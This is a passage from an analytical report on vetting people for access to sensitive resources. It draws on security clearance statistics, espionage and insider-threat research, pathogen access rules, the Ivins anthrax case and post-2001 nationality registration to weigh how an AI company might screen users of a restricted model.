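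If there is a heightened risk, Haddad can try to mitigate it by showing that her sister's job makes a conflict unlikely, or that her own ties to the United States are so deep that she would put the country first. She could also argue that contact is casual and infrequent, though that is hard to claim about a sister. Reporting foreign contacts promptly helps her, and hiding them is a concern in its own right. Benjamin Bishop broke this part of the rules when he changed his girlfriend's name to a man's in his report.

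Foreign preference is about Haddad's own choices. Keeping her Jordanian citizenship would not by itself disqualify her. The government would need objective evidence that her citizenship conflicted with American interests or that she had tried to conceal it. Failing to report a Jordanian passport, entering the United States on it, or seeking a post in the Jordanian government would all count against her. Having the citizenship only through birth or her parents would be a mitigating fact.

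These two guidelines require much more than a nationality test does, and someone with ties to a dangerous place can still be approved. In June 2017 the Department of Defense (2017) formally notified an applicant that it intended to refuse access because of the applicant's ties to Afghanistan. The applicant asked for a hearing, and in December the administrative judge granted access, although Afghanistan was then at war and terrorist groups operated there. The case concerned sensitive rather than classified information, but the judge applied the same guideline on foreign influence.

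A rule that refused everyone with relatives or property in Afghanistan would have taken minutes to apply and excluded this person. The hearing took half a year, which is practical for a job but much less so for a subscription to an AI model.

### How many people fail, and on what grounds

The government has not published one denial rate for everybody. The rates it has published differ widely between agencies.

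| Period | Agency | Denied | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | National Security Agency | 9.2% | – |
| 2014 | CIA | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| 2014 | FBI | 0.1% | – |
| Fiscal 2017 | Ten unnamed intelligence agencies | 0.0–5.9% | 0.0–2.3% |
| Fiscal 2021 | Defense Department, all cases | 0.22% (both together) | |

The 2014 rates come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015), and the 2017 rates from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. ODNI blacked out the denial rates for 2019. The last row comes from *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's 2026 post on a job board for cleared workers. Jones divided 1,810 denials and revocations by 836,461 cases. Those cases included checks for building passes and general fitness for a job, so the denial rate for clearances alone was probably higher.

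The FBI's applicants were probably not 90 times as trustworthy as the National Security Agency's. ODNI explains that some agencies drop people at an earlier review of their fitness for federal employment and never record a clearance denial. The 2021 count also conflicts with another source. A Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency briefing from that autumn (DCSA, 2021) lists about 2,500 denials and revocations among contractors alone, more than Jones's figure for the whole department, so the two must cover different periods or count different things.

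The data are also often wrong. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked what seven agencies had reported for one quarter of 2024 and found 42% of the data on clearance decisions inaccurate or incomplete. According to Jones, one agency had reported 839 top-secret decisions for contractors, but GAO could find only 142 in the agency's records.

In October 2017 Daniel Payne, director of the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, sent a member of Congress a breakdown of the grounds on which the Defense Department had refused clearances to 486 contractors that year. He also listed the grounds for suspending the clearances of 114 people.

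| Guideline | Cited in 486 denials | Cited in 114 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 378 | 6 |
| Personal conduct, including dishonesty | 102 | 14 |
| Drugs | 66 | 14 |
| Crime | 63 | 39 |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 6 |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 2 |
| Alcohol | 21 | 1 |
| Sexual behaviour | 3 | 8 |
| Psychological conditions | 2 | 11 |
| Handling protected information | – | 6 |
| Use of computer systems | – | 6 |
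| Allegiance | – | 1 |

Some denials rested on several guidelines. Of all the denials, 78% were based at least partly on finances, and at most 12% (56 cases) involved one or both of the foreign guidelines. In a typical recent case, *ISCR Case No. 25-01161*, Ross (2026) refused a clearance on finances alone, more than two years after the applicant had submitted the form.

Debt probably dominates the table because it is common and easy to find in credit records. The table can't show that debtors are more dangerous than people with foreign ties, since Payne did not report how many applicants with debts or relatives abroad passed.

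In fiscal 2017, foreign influence was the most common single reason that intelligence agencies gave for clearance cases lasting more than a year, with finances second, although most of the delayed cases involved several issues. In effect, the agencies use foreign ties to choose whom to examine more closely, which is the better use of an attribute that predicts misuse only weakly. Harmless people with foreign ties still wait for months and sometimes lose a job offer.

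The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals decided 462 appeals against clearance refusals in 2021 and granted 127 of them (27%), according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022). Only people who thought they could win would have appealed, so the share of all refusals that were mistaken could be much lower.

### Whether the guidelines predict betrayal

In a review paid for by the US government, the consultancy EASI Consult (2009) examined the evidence behind four of the security clearance guidelines: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. The review, which became public in 2016, found no study that measured how well evidence of disloyalty predicts later security violations, and almost no research on security behaviour in general.

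The reviewers had to use evidence from other fields. They examined how well one theory predicted cheating in exams, heavy drinking and dangerous driving. The theory explains deliberate acts by a person's attitudes, the expectations of others and a sense of control. In one study, students' stated intention to cheat correlated with their dishonesty at r = 0.52. This gives some support to asking people about their intentions, but cheating in an exam is very different from an analyst selling secrets.

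The reviewers concluded that no clear pattern of foreign attachments reliably shows that someone will put another country first. The closest evidence concerned dual citizenship. In surveys of Latino immigrants who had become US citizens, 60% of those with two citizenships described themselves as American, compared with 73% of those with only one. The dual citizens were also less likely to vote. People who feel less American may be more willing to pass on secrets, but the surveys did not test this. The reviewers also found that many people hold two strong national identities without the conflict that the guidelines assume.

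The best evidence about actual spies comes from an earlier edition of Herbig's study. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) found that 80% of 150 American spies had shown at least one of the problems listed in the guidelines. But Herbig and Wiskoff warn that such problems cannot by themselves predict espionage, because they are also common among loyal people and spying is rare.

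As with foreign contacts, nobody has measured how common such problems are among loyal staff. If 20% of all cleared people have had one, the likelihood ratio is 4. If half have, it is 1.6. Herbig's later count suggests that about 1.4 cleared Americans a year began spying and were eventually identified, out of roughly 4 million, or one in 3 million. A ratio of 4 would raise the yearly rate to about one in 750,000 for people who have had such a problem.

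Coercion was rare, as in Herbig's later study. Money was the sole or main motive for 84 of the 150 spies. Herbig and Wiskoff could identify only one who spied because of threats against relatives abroad, Svetlana Tumanova, whose family was in the Soviet Union.

Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments, such as relatives or friends abroad, compared with 6% of those without. This is consistent with the idea that foreign ties help recruiters reach people, but again the figures cover only people who spied.

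### Refused people never get the chance to offend

Coercion through relatives is rare in the records of spies, perhaps because foreign services seldom use it, or perhaps because adjudicators have rejected most of the people on whom it would have worked. The records would look much the same in either case.

An invented example shows how little we can learn from such records. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for clearances and 100,000 of them have serious debts. The government refuses 90,000 of the debtors and clears everyone else. If one in 100,000 people would spy, whether or not they have debts, we should expect nine spies among the 900,000 cleared people without debts and 0.1 among the 10,000 cleared debtors.

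Even if debt made someone ten times as likely to spy, the expected number of spies among the admitted debtors would rise only to one, and more than a third of the time there would be none. An analyst who found nine spies, none of them debtors, could not tell whether the rule had prevented nine more betrayals or had needlessly turned away 90,000 people.

Adjudicators clear applicants in debt when they have good excuses or repayment plans, so the debtors who get clearances are probably safer than those who are refused. A study comparing cleared debtors with other clearance holders would therefore tend to make debt look less risky than it is.

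Of the 486 contractors in Payne's letter, 165 had a chance to offend before they were refused, because they held interim clearances, which let people begin work while investigators finish. Of these, 151 had failed to disclose a problem that the first checks missed. One man had been charged with raping a child and did not disclose the resulting conviction. Payne gave the reasons for ending their access but did not report whether any of the 165 had mishandled secrets while they had it. That would be worth finding out, although 165 people are far too few to reveal anything about espionage.

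The government could learn more by studying more common offences, such as taking files home, and by comparing people who only just passed with people whom a more lenient adjudicator approved on similar facts. AI companies face the same problem in a milder form. If a company refuses every applicant who lacks a university post, it will never learn how they would have behaved. It could find out by giving a few of them, chosen at random, access to a closely monitored version of the model.

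### From a single check to continuous vetting

Even a well-tested guideline could not catch a spy who was loyal when checked. Herbig and Wiskoff report that very few people apply for access intending to spy. Larry Wu-tai Chin, who joined the CIA in 1952 and became a US citizen in 1965, seems to have been one, since he apparently began working for the Chinese Communists as a student in the 1940s. Ana Montes, whom Cuba had recruited before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, was another. The number may be low partly because vetting deters such applicants or screens them out before anyone learns what they intend.

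Most of the 150 spies decided to spy after they had been cleared. About a quarter had gone through a divorce, a death or another personal crisis in the months before they tried to spy. At least six were spying when the government rechecked them and renewed their clearances. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia for five years, later moved into the FBI's personnel security work.

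Herbig and Wiskoff therefore advised the government to focus more on people who already had access. The old system reinvestigated people with top-secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten, so someone could divorce, fall into debt and visit an embassy between two checks. Continuous vetting compares cleared people with criminal, financial and other records throughout the year and alerts an official when something changes. The Defense Department had 1,115,384 people in an early version in fiscal 2017, according to ClearanceJobs. By fiscal 2025 the government was vetting about 4.18 million people this way, DCSA (2025) reports.

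The change makes screening depend more on behaviour, but only on behaviour that leaves a record. In 2017 finances, drugs and crime each accounted for roughly 30% of the alerts, and alcohol and sexual behaviour for nearly all the rest. A credit file does not show a friendship with a foreign officer. Spies who are paid may be easier to detect. Of the 84 who acted mainly for money, 40 bought homes or cars beyond their means or spent so freely that people around them noticed.

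Nobody has shown that continuous vetting catches more spies than the old system did. Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford studied the subject in *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services* (1991) because the Defense Department knew so little about whether its checks on cleared staff worked. The department has since greatly expanded those checks, yet GAO found that 86% of the continuous-vetting data it examined in 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. That data came from agencies' reports to ODNI, and the alerts themselves may be more reliable.

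An AI company can monitor its vetted users more directly than the Defense Department can monitor cleared analysts. The department has to infer what an analyst is doing from bank and police records, while the company can see every request a user makes to its model and check whether the work still matches what the user said it would be.

### Who may handle anthrax

The closest parallel to restricting access to dangerous AI is the control of dangerous germs, which scientists need for vaccines but a skilled person could use as weapons. The US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that includes the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Anyone who works with them needs federal approval, and the FBI first checks whether the law defines that person as a "restricted person".

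Congress wrote most of the categories into the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, while the country was still dealing with the anthrax letters.

| Type of attribute | Who is barred |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents |
| Immigration status | Foreigners in the United States unlawfully |
| Criminal record | People convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison; fugitives |
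| Other conduct | Unlawful drug users; people whom the armed forces discharged dishonourably |
| Mental health | People whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent or committed to an institution |
| Affiliation | Members and agents of terrorist organisations; agents of the listed governments |

A 2002 law also lets the government refuse approval to people it reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of acting for a foreign power.

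The nationality category is much narrower than the order of 12 June 2026. It covers only a few countries and doesn't apply to green card holders. A visiting Iranian microbiologist cannot work with anthrax, while a visiting Canadian or Chinese one can if nothing else disqualifies them. The countries come from a State Department list made to punish governments that support terrorism, so the category is a poor guide to which countries want biological weapons. The Soviet Union was never on the list, although it ran the biological weapons program Biopreparat.

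Several other categories match those that bar people from buying guns in the United States. Most can be checked quickly against a court record or database entry, without anyone having to judge the applicant's character. The FBI refuses very few of the people it assesses, perhaps because microbiologists are law-abiding or because laboratories don't put forward people they know will fail. A low refusal rate can't show that the people who pass are safe.

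### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had sent the spores, acting alone. Ivins was an American-born microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland since 1980, and he had helped the FBI analyse the letters. He died of an overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, so he was never tried.

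If the Justice Department is right, Bruce Ivins carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history, and almost any screening system would have approved him. He was a citizen with a doctorate, a government post, a security clearance and a legitimate reason to grow anthrax. He had no conviction that would have made him a restricted person. The FBI's pathogen checks began after the attacks, and he kept working with anthrax for years under them.

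A federal judge authorised a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff to study Ivins's sealed medical records. In a report released in 2011, the panel concluded that Ivins had a long history of mental illness and disturbing behaviour before the Army hired him. He had become obsessed with a student sorority, burgled its houses and stolen a former colleague's laboratory notebook. The panel judged that this history would have disqualified him from a clearance. It also found that the Army could have discovered the history, because Ivins had consented to the release of his records, but that officials did not follow up properly.

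On this account, the information needed to stop Ivins concerned his conduct and was available before he received access. But the panel was looking back at one man whom it already had strong reason to think guilty. Mental illness is a very poor predictor on its own. According to Jones, the Defense Department made about 2.4 million clearance decisions between 2012 and 2018, and 46,985 of them involved psychological issues. It refused or revoked clearances for psychological reasons alone in 12 cases, and for a mix of psychological and other reasons in another 380. Refusing all 46,985 would have excluded many harmless people and taught others to avoid seeing a doctor. Ivins's burglaries were a more specific warning, because few scientists commit burglary.

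The case against Ivins also has serious gaps. The FBI relied heavily on genetic evidence that the spores came from a flask in his care, but more than 100 people had access to that material. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from, and GAO later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Investigators found no spores in Ivins's home or car, and some colleagues doubted that he could have prepared so much dried material unnoticed. Ivins passed a polygraph in 2002. Investigators later attributed this to countermeasures, but polygraphs are too inaccurate to settle the question either way.

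The FBI had already focused for years on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another American scientist who had worked at the same institute and had also seemed to fit the profile. The government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million in 2008 and cleared him.

The government changed the rules after the case. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, have had to assess each worker's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from the workers and their colleagues. Such a system might have revealed Ivins's history in time if he was the sender. If he was innocent, acting on the same warning signs would have removed a vaccine researcher and left the attacker in place.

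## What insider-threat research shows about warning signs

Since the anthrax case, laboratories have relied on workers and their colleagues to report warning signs. Researchers have been trying to identify such signs since the 1980s, first by interviewing imprisoned spies and collecting case files, and later by using software to analyze computer logs. Most started with known offenders, so they can estimate how common a sign is among offenders, but very few also measured how common it is among colleagues who did no harm.

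### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems, buildings or people. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) uses a narrower Defense Department definition, limited to people who use that access, knowingly or not, to harm national security.

An AI company employee with access to a model's weights is clearly an insider in the broad sense. A scientist whom the company has vetted for a restricted model is close to one, because the scientist has permission to use it, a record, and colleagues who would notice a change in behaviour. But the evidence about that scientist is split between the AI company, which has the requests, and the employer, which may know about a divorce or a quarrel with a manager.

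Insider-threat research is a guide to the behaviour of staff and vetted users, but a poor guide to that of the general public. Someone who has just opened an account is not an insider, because nobody has vetted them and they have no usual pattern of work to depart from. A thief using a stolen key is not an insider either, even though the requests come from an approved account. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has compared insiders' activity with that of outside intruders in monitoring data. According to its *Our Approach*, outsiders who take over an account do not behave like real employees.

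### What spies told their interviewers

For Project Slammer, psychologists, psychiatrists and agents from eight US federal agencies interviewed 45 convicted spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. They also interviewed 38 relatives, colleagues and other associates of 26 of the spies. An early plan, the CIA's *Understanding Espionage*, proposed giving the spies psychological tests and comparing the results with those of any tests they had taken when the government hired them. Unlike an interview in prison, the comparison could show whether a person had changed.

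The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes how the spies remembered themselves. All those studied by then were men, and most had volunteered. Each had thought himself special and deserving, felt his options narrowing, and regarded spying as a victimless crime. They found security rules easy to get around and concluded that the information could not matter much. When they had to explain new wealth or foreign travel, people believed them. Many told a wife, lover or close friend what they were doing. Almost all had first thought of spying after reaching a position of trust, which agrees with Herbig and Wiskoff's larger count.

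Based on the spies' experience, the interviewers also rated the polygraph as the most consistently effective security measure. But they had met only spies who were caught, so the sample included nobody who had beaten the polygraph and was never caught. Prisoners also have reasons to blame circumstances for their crimes.

The FBI released the raw interviews to approved researchers in 2010, and MITRE turned them into data. It began with 2,006 variables, kept 679 of good quality, and compared the spies with US national averages, according to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*. Most Americans have never held a sensitive government job, so some differences between the spies and the nation will be differences between government staff and everyone else. Also, if an analyst tested all 679 variables at the usual 5% level and none had any real link to spying, about 34 would still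 appear to differ by chance. MITRE planned to collect the same data from employees it could assume to be loyal, but still needed funding.

### Debts, divorces and other crises

Herbig checked whether each of the 209 Americans in the Defense Department's database had personal problems in the six months before they began spying. A person can appear in several rows.

| Problem or change before spying began | People | Share of 209 |
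|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| New extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Radical change in behaviour | 16 | 8% |
| Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |

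Herbig also looked for a trigger, a last event that turned a long-running problem into a decision. Someone going through a costly divorce might cope for months, then contact an embassy after one more lawyer's bill. She found an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in 16, a separation or divorce in five and a threat in two.

These are minimum figures, because such details were often missing from the sources. The larger problem, as with foreign contacts, is the lack of figures for loyal staff. About 12% of Americans moved home each year in the early 2010s, or roughly 6% in any six months, the same share as in the table. On these numbers, a recent move is not a warning sign, but debt may be. The likelihood ratio for debt would be 2.2 if 15% of comparable staff had trouble with it, but 1 if a third did.

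Debt may also be the wrong thing to measure. MITRE (2026) is testing indicators of how much people worry about money, because this can't be inferred from the amount they owe. Two colleagues can have the same loan and only one of them worry about it, and an adjudicator couldn't tell which one from their credit reports.

Unexplained wealth is a more promising sign than debt. Herbig found it in 44 of the 209 cases, always while the spying was under way. It therefore appears too late to prevent the first betrayal, and the Slammer interviews showed that a spy could usually explain it away.

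### Sabotage, theft and fraud

Spies are a small part of the insider problem. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute collects cases of employees and contractors who damaged computer systems, stole company secrets or committed fraud. The programme and the US Secret Service analysed 150 insider computer crimes in industries such as banking, and CERT researchers then modelled 30 sabotage cases in detail (Software Engineering Institute, 2008). An earlier report found that sabotage and espionage cases shared features including stressful events beforehand, worrying behaviour that others could see, and broken rules that the organisation missed or ignored (Software Engineering Institute, 2006).

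Shaw and Sellers gathered figures from insider-threat research. In one study of people who attacked critical computer systems, 30% had significant earlier violations, including arrests. In a 2010 analysis, 80% of offenders had already drawn their organisation's attention through lateness, absence, arguments or security breaches. In 31% of insider attacks on financial firms, someone else, most often a colleague, had specific information about the plan.

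Of the insiders who gave secrets to a foreign government, 92% had first suffered at least one bad event at work, such as a poor performance review, a stressful workplace or trouble with colleagues. Most people who have held a job for several years could name one, and these studies did not count such events among colleagues who stole nothing.

In the CERT Division's cases, theft of intellectual property for a foreign organisation cost the victim four times as much on average as theft for a domestic one. This supports spending more to prevent foreign-directed theft. It doesn't show that foreign employees steal more often, because the comparison is based on who received the secrets, not who took them.

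Herbig reports evidence that insiders who steal from or damage an organisation often do so as they leave, especially if the employer forced them out. A trusted access programme could therefore close a user's account on the day they leave the institution that vouched for them, which requires no judgement of their character. The institution would have to notify the programme of the departure.

### The critical path, and one case

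Shaw and Sellers arranged the recurring features of these cases into a sequence, which they call the critical path:

- **Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric illness that affects judgement, difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary.
- **Stressors** are personal, professional or financial events that put pressure on those weaknesses.
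- **Concerning behaviour** is what colleagues and managers can then see, from rows and security violations to unreported travel.
- **Poor organisational response** means that managers ignore the behaviour, fail to investigate, or react in a way that makes matters worse.

Risk grows as these accumulate, roughly in that order, and good management or a change in circumstances can take a person off the path.

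One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who gave a vast number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. The predispositions they list include a history of psychological problems and old links with hackers. The stressors include family breakdown, bullying and lost jobs. Manning was recommended for discharge as early as basic training. Manning was later reprimanded for posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility, reacted violently to a performance review, and was demoted. The Army deployed Manning against psychological advice. After the violent episode, it took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to secret networks.

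The Army's last mistake with Manning was leaving the classified access in place after officers had decided that Manning was unsafe with a gun and planned a discharge. The Army could have corrected this without a theory of who becomes a leaker.

The list of predispositions is much weaker. It includes a diagnosis of gender identity disorder, with no evidence that people with that diagnosis leak more often than others. Shaw and Sellers likewise treat Ana Montes's travels as a possible sign, including summers with her family in Puerto Rico, which is part of the United States. They suggest that Cuba may have recruited her in Madrid, although Herbig's account places the recruitment in Washington. This is hindsight bias. An investigator who knows that someone became a spy or leaker can search that person's whole life for signs and will nearly always find some, but might find just as many in a loyal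 colleague's life.

Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever offend, and that the ability to predict who will is "not well established". MITRE argues that the critical path was not developed scientifically and that nobody should use it to make predictions, detect insiders or produce risk scores. Shaw (2024) defends it as a useful aid to thinking and says that more than 2,000 practitioners have trained in it. Both sides have a stake in the argument. Shaw's company has helped turn the critical path into scoring tools, one of which takes about two hours per person and another about 20 minutes, and MITRE is building its own framework.

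### Tests against people who had not offended

The critical path's developers pilot-tested their score on three groups. Employees known to be good averaged 14.8, those referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and past offenders averaged 51.7. The groups came out in the right order, which is stronger evidence than case histories, but the developers describe the result as preliminary.

The score would probably work less well in advance than the gap suggests. The offenders came from archived cases, in which investigators had already interviewed relatives and read emails. The score mostly adds up points, so a more detailed file will tend to produce a higher total. A fairer test would give scorers each offender's record from a year before the offence, mixed with the records of loyal colleagues, without saying which was which.

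Averages also don't show what share of harmless people score above the cut-off, which matters most when restricting access. If only 1% of the roughly 4 million Americans with clearances scored as high as a typical offender, that would be 40,000 people. By comparison, fewer than two cleared Americans a year begin spying and are later identified.

In a second pilot, the developers scored individuals several times as they moved towards an offence, and the scores rose. Everyone in that group went on to offend, so the pilot can't show how often scores rise in people who never offend.

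*The prince of insiders* instead compared thieves with the normal population. Its researchers had large language models rate the personality of each thief in 86 cases of intellectual property theft, using court documents. The thieves scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for gain. But a court document about a theft describes someone deceiving an employer, so a model that reads it will probably rate that person as manipulative. If the population scores came from people answering questions about themselves, as such norms usually do, the two sets of scores don't measure the same thing.

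Shaw defines disgruntlement as unusual levels of anger, blame and a sense of victimhood compared with one's peers, and reports that these levels separated employees who showed signs of insider risk from others who were merely unhappy. This is the right kind of comparison because both groups had similar complaints, but the outcome was signs of risk rather than actual crimes. MITRE has found that software for detecting emotion in employees' messages flags too much irrelevant material to be worth using to identify disgruntled employees, though it can help establish intent once other evidence has raised suspicion.

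Personality tests have the same problem. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the research for the Defense Department and interviewed nine specialists in psychological assessment. They judged that there is solid evidence linking traits such as narcissism to insider attacks, but found that some of the relevant traits are so common that using them for prediction would produce many false positives. About one American in ten has a personality disorder. Even if the rate among people with security clearances were half that, around 200,000 of them would have one.

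Applicants can also deliberately distort their answers. Baweja and colleagues cite research in which 24% to 50% of job applicants did so. They advise against testing everyone and propose starting with people in the most sensitive jobs. They also suggest studying lesser misconduct at work, which is common enough to measure whether a test predicts it.

### Expert scores and simulated offices

Because real offenders are so few, some researchers have tested their models against expert opinion. In 2012, Frank Greitzer and colleagues built a model that scores employees on signs such as stress and disgruntlement, then checked whether its scores agreed with the judgements of human resources and management professionals. Good agreement would show that the model can stand in for a manager, but the managers could still be wrong, and they had learned what a dangerous employee looks like from the same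 well-known cases.

In Greitzer's later work with a colleague, Purl, experts gave a warning sign less weight as it got older, and the weight they gave several signs together was not the sum of the individual weights. A score that awards a fixed number of points for each sign therefore does not match even the expert opinions it should reproduce.

Other researchers use artificial data. OODA Loop's *Is Your Insider Threat Risk Management Program Ripe for Innovation* mentions the Software Engineering Institute's Insider Threat Test Dataset, which contains computer-generated logs of logins, emails, web visits and file copying at an imaginary company. The designers inserted a few malicious employees into the logs, so they know who the offenders are and have a complete comparison group.

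In 2017, Aaron Tuor and colleagues tested neural networks on simulated records of 4,000 employees, five of them malicious. On average, their best model ranked the malicious activity as more unusual than about 95.5% of all activity. An analyst who read each day's records from most to least suspicious would still go through roughly 180 harmless employees before reaching a typical offender.

Detecting insider threats would be harder in real workplaces than in simulations. A simulation's designers decide both what normal work looks like and how attacks differ from it, so a detector may only be learning their assumptions. Real employees change projects, cover for sick colleagues and work strange hours before a deadline. Some versions of the simulated data also have a far higher share of offenders than any ordinary workplace, including one with 70 among 1,000 employees.

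Real insiders also try not to stand out. MITRE, which studies records of actual cases in a closed laboratory, finds that they hide theft in their ordinary work and sometimes never need to touch a computer or break a rule. It therefore disputes the value of common methods that look for anomalies. MITRE says that combinations of signs in remote workers' computer activity have produced far fewer false positives and misses than single signs. It compares the cases with normal activity in the same organisations, which most of this field doesn't do. But it shares its framework only with vetted organisations and hasn't published the error rates, so outsiders can't check how large the improvement is.

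### Conduct against profiles

Across these study designs, offenders resemble each other in their conduct and recent troubles but not in their demographics. Baweja and colleagues found no single accepted profile of an insider attacker. Other researchers coded 392 variables for 83 cases of people who had taken information or other resources from the Defense Department. They also found no demographic profile, but they found common behaviour at points where a manager could have stepped in.

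That result supports behavioural tests less strongly than it seems to. A researcher with hundreds of variables can find some worrying conduct in most people's lives, but has only one age and one birthplace to check for each person. Conspicuous behaviour also helps investigators catch people, so quiet offenders are missing from the files. Some personal attributes can still be useful even though no single profile fits all offenders, as the high share of naturalised citizens among the recent spies in Herbig's data showed.

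Conduct is a better warning sign the closer it is to the crime. In a hypothetical company of 10,000 people, five are stealing secrets. Four of the five have drawn attention for lateness, arguments or minor breaches, in line with the 80% that Shaw and Sellers report. If a fifth of the other staff have done the same, the company has 2,003 people to examine, of whom four are thieves. Thieves are four times as likely as other staff to show these signs, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If three of the thieves and ten harmless colleagues have copied hundreds of files from outside their own projects, the company has 13 people to examine, of whom three are thieves. An AI company can observe this second kind of conduct itself, so it has little need for information about users' personal lives, such as a divorce.

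Some signs are visible only to colleagues, who seldom report them. In a 1994 opinion poll, Americans were evenly split between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and first trying to talk the person out of it. Government staff in later focus groups said they would report conduct that was serious and clearly connected with security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were much less willing to report drinking or marital trouble. An institution that vouches for users of a restricted model would probably get more reports if it asked colleagues to report password sharing rather than moods.

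A clumsy reaction to a warning sign can also do harm. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. That is an offender's own excuse, but a company that treats thousands of harmless people as suspects could make the same mistake many times.

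## What mass screening at borders, airports and banks shows

Screening programmes start with everybody, whereas insider-threat researchers mostly work backwards from people who offended. Screening records can therefore show how many harmless people a test flags for each offender it finds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States registered foreign visitors by nationality, and its airport officers later began watching passengers for signs of fear or lying. Banks check who their customers are and then monitor their payments.

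### Registering visitors by nationality

The National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS) began on 11 September 2002. Border inspectors fingerprinted and photographed visitors from Iran, Iraq, Libya, Sudan and Syria, and questioned them under oath. From 1 October they did the same with men aged 16 to 45 from Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Inspectors and consular officers could also order visitors from any other country to register.

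The scheme also covered people who were already in the country. Between November 2002 and April 2003, immigration offices called in men and boys aged 16 or over who had come on temporary visas from 24 predominantly Muslim countries and North Korea. US citizens, green card holders, refugees and asylum applicants did not have to register, even if they were born in one of those countries. Officers compared registrants' fingerprints with databases of known or suspected terrorists, serious criminals and wanted people.

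By 30 September 2003, 177,260 people had registered, 93,741 at the border and 83,519 at offices inside the country, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Changes to National Security Entry/Exit Registration System (NSEERS)* (2003). The government had issued 13,799 notices to appear, which start deportation proceedings. It had detained 2,870 people and counted 143 criminals.

Nearly all the deportation cases came from the call-in. *Crisis Management and Response Post-September 11*, by staff of the 9/11 Commission, reports that officials processed 16% of call-in registrants, about 13,000 people, for removal. These people had broken immigration rules, for example by staying after a visa expired. NSEERS didn't call in people from unlisted countries such as Brazil or Britain, so the 16% can't show whether people from the listed countries broke the rules more often than other visitors.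 Overstaying a visa is also weak evidence that someone is a terrorist.

### What the scheme found about terrorism

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told the commission's staff that 11 of about 140,000 registrants had a connection to terrorism. The staff went through the 11 cases and could not clearly credit the scheme with any of them:

- Six people had registered through the call-in, but it was unclear whether registering had led to their arrest.
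- Inspectors had turned two away at the border because they were on a watchlist, which would have happened without NSEERS.
- One had failed to register, and officers arrested that person on grounds the staff could not establish.
- One was under arrest, but the staff did not know whether the scheme had applied to that person.
- One was still at large.

The denominator is also too small. By May 2004 the government had registered 141,168 people at the border and 83,909 through the call-in, and the 11 cases came from both groups. If few people were counted twice, DHS was claiming about one connection for every 20,000 registrants.

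A connection to terrorism is also much weaker evidence than a conviction. When the government abolished the scheme in 2016, the ACLU (2016), a civil liberties group that opposed it, said the scheme had produced no terrorism convictions in nearly a decade. No conviction appears in DHS's published statistics from 2003 or in the rule that abolished the scheme.

The government ran other programmes at the time that also singled out people by nationality, with similar results.

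| Programme | Whom it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 20-day hold on visas | Men aged 16 to 45 from 26 countries | No visa refused |
| Visas Condor | Some visa applicants from 26 countries; about 130,000 name checks | No visa refused on the ground that the applicant was a terrorist |
| Absconder initiative, first phase | 5,932 people who had ignored deportation orders, from countries with an al-Qaeda presence | 14 referred to the FBI; none prosecuted or deported on terrorism grounds |

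These zeros could mean that almost no terrorists were in the groups, or that the checks couldn't recognise them. If the name checks had been perfect, finding nobody in 130,000 would suggest that fewer than about one applicant in 43,000 was a terrorist. But a name check finds only people whom some agency already suspects. The CIA withdrew from Visas Condor in September 2002 because it had learned nothing significant from the applicants. It was already putting its important information on the watchlist that consular officers used to check the same applicants.

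Officials used nationality to choose whom to examine, but they had no good second test to apply. The National Research Council described the same problem with the polygraph. The officials' records were also poor. In the absconder initiative, 271 of the 5,932 supposed fugitives turned out to be lawful permanent residents or naturalised citizens.

In late 2001 the Justice Department began interviewing several thousand visitors from countries with an al-Qaeda presence. It entered the results in a database but never analysed them, so the government learned less than it could have. The commission's staff concluded that the system's designers had not built it to allow analysis.

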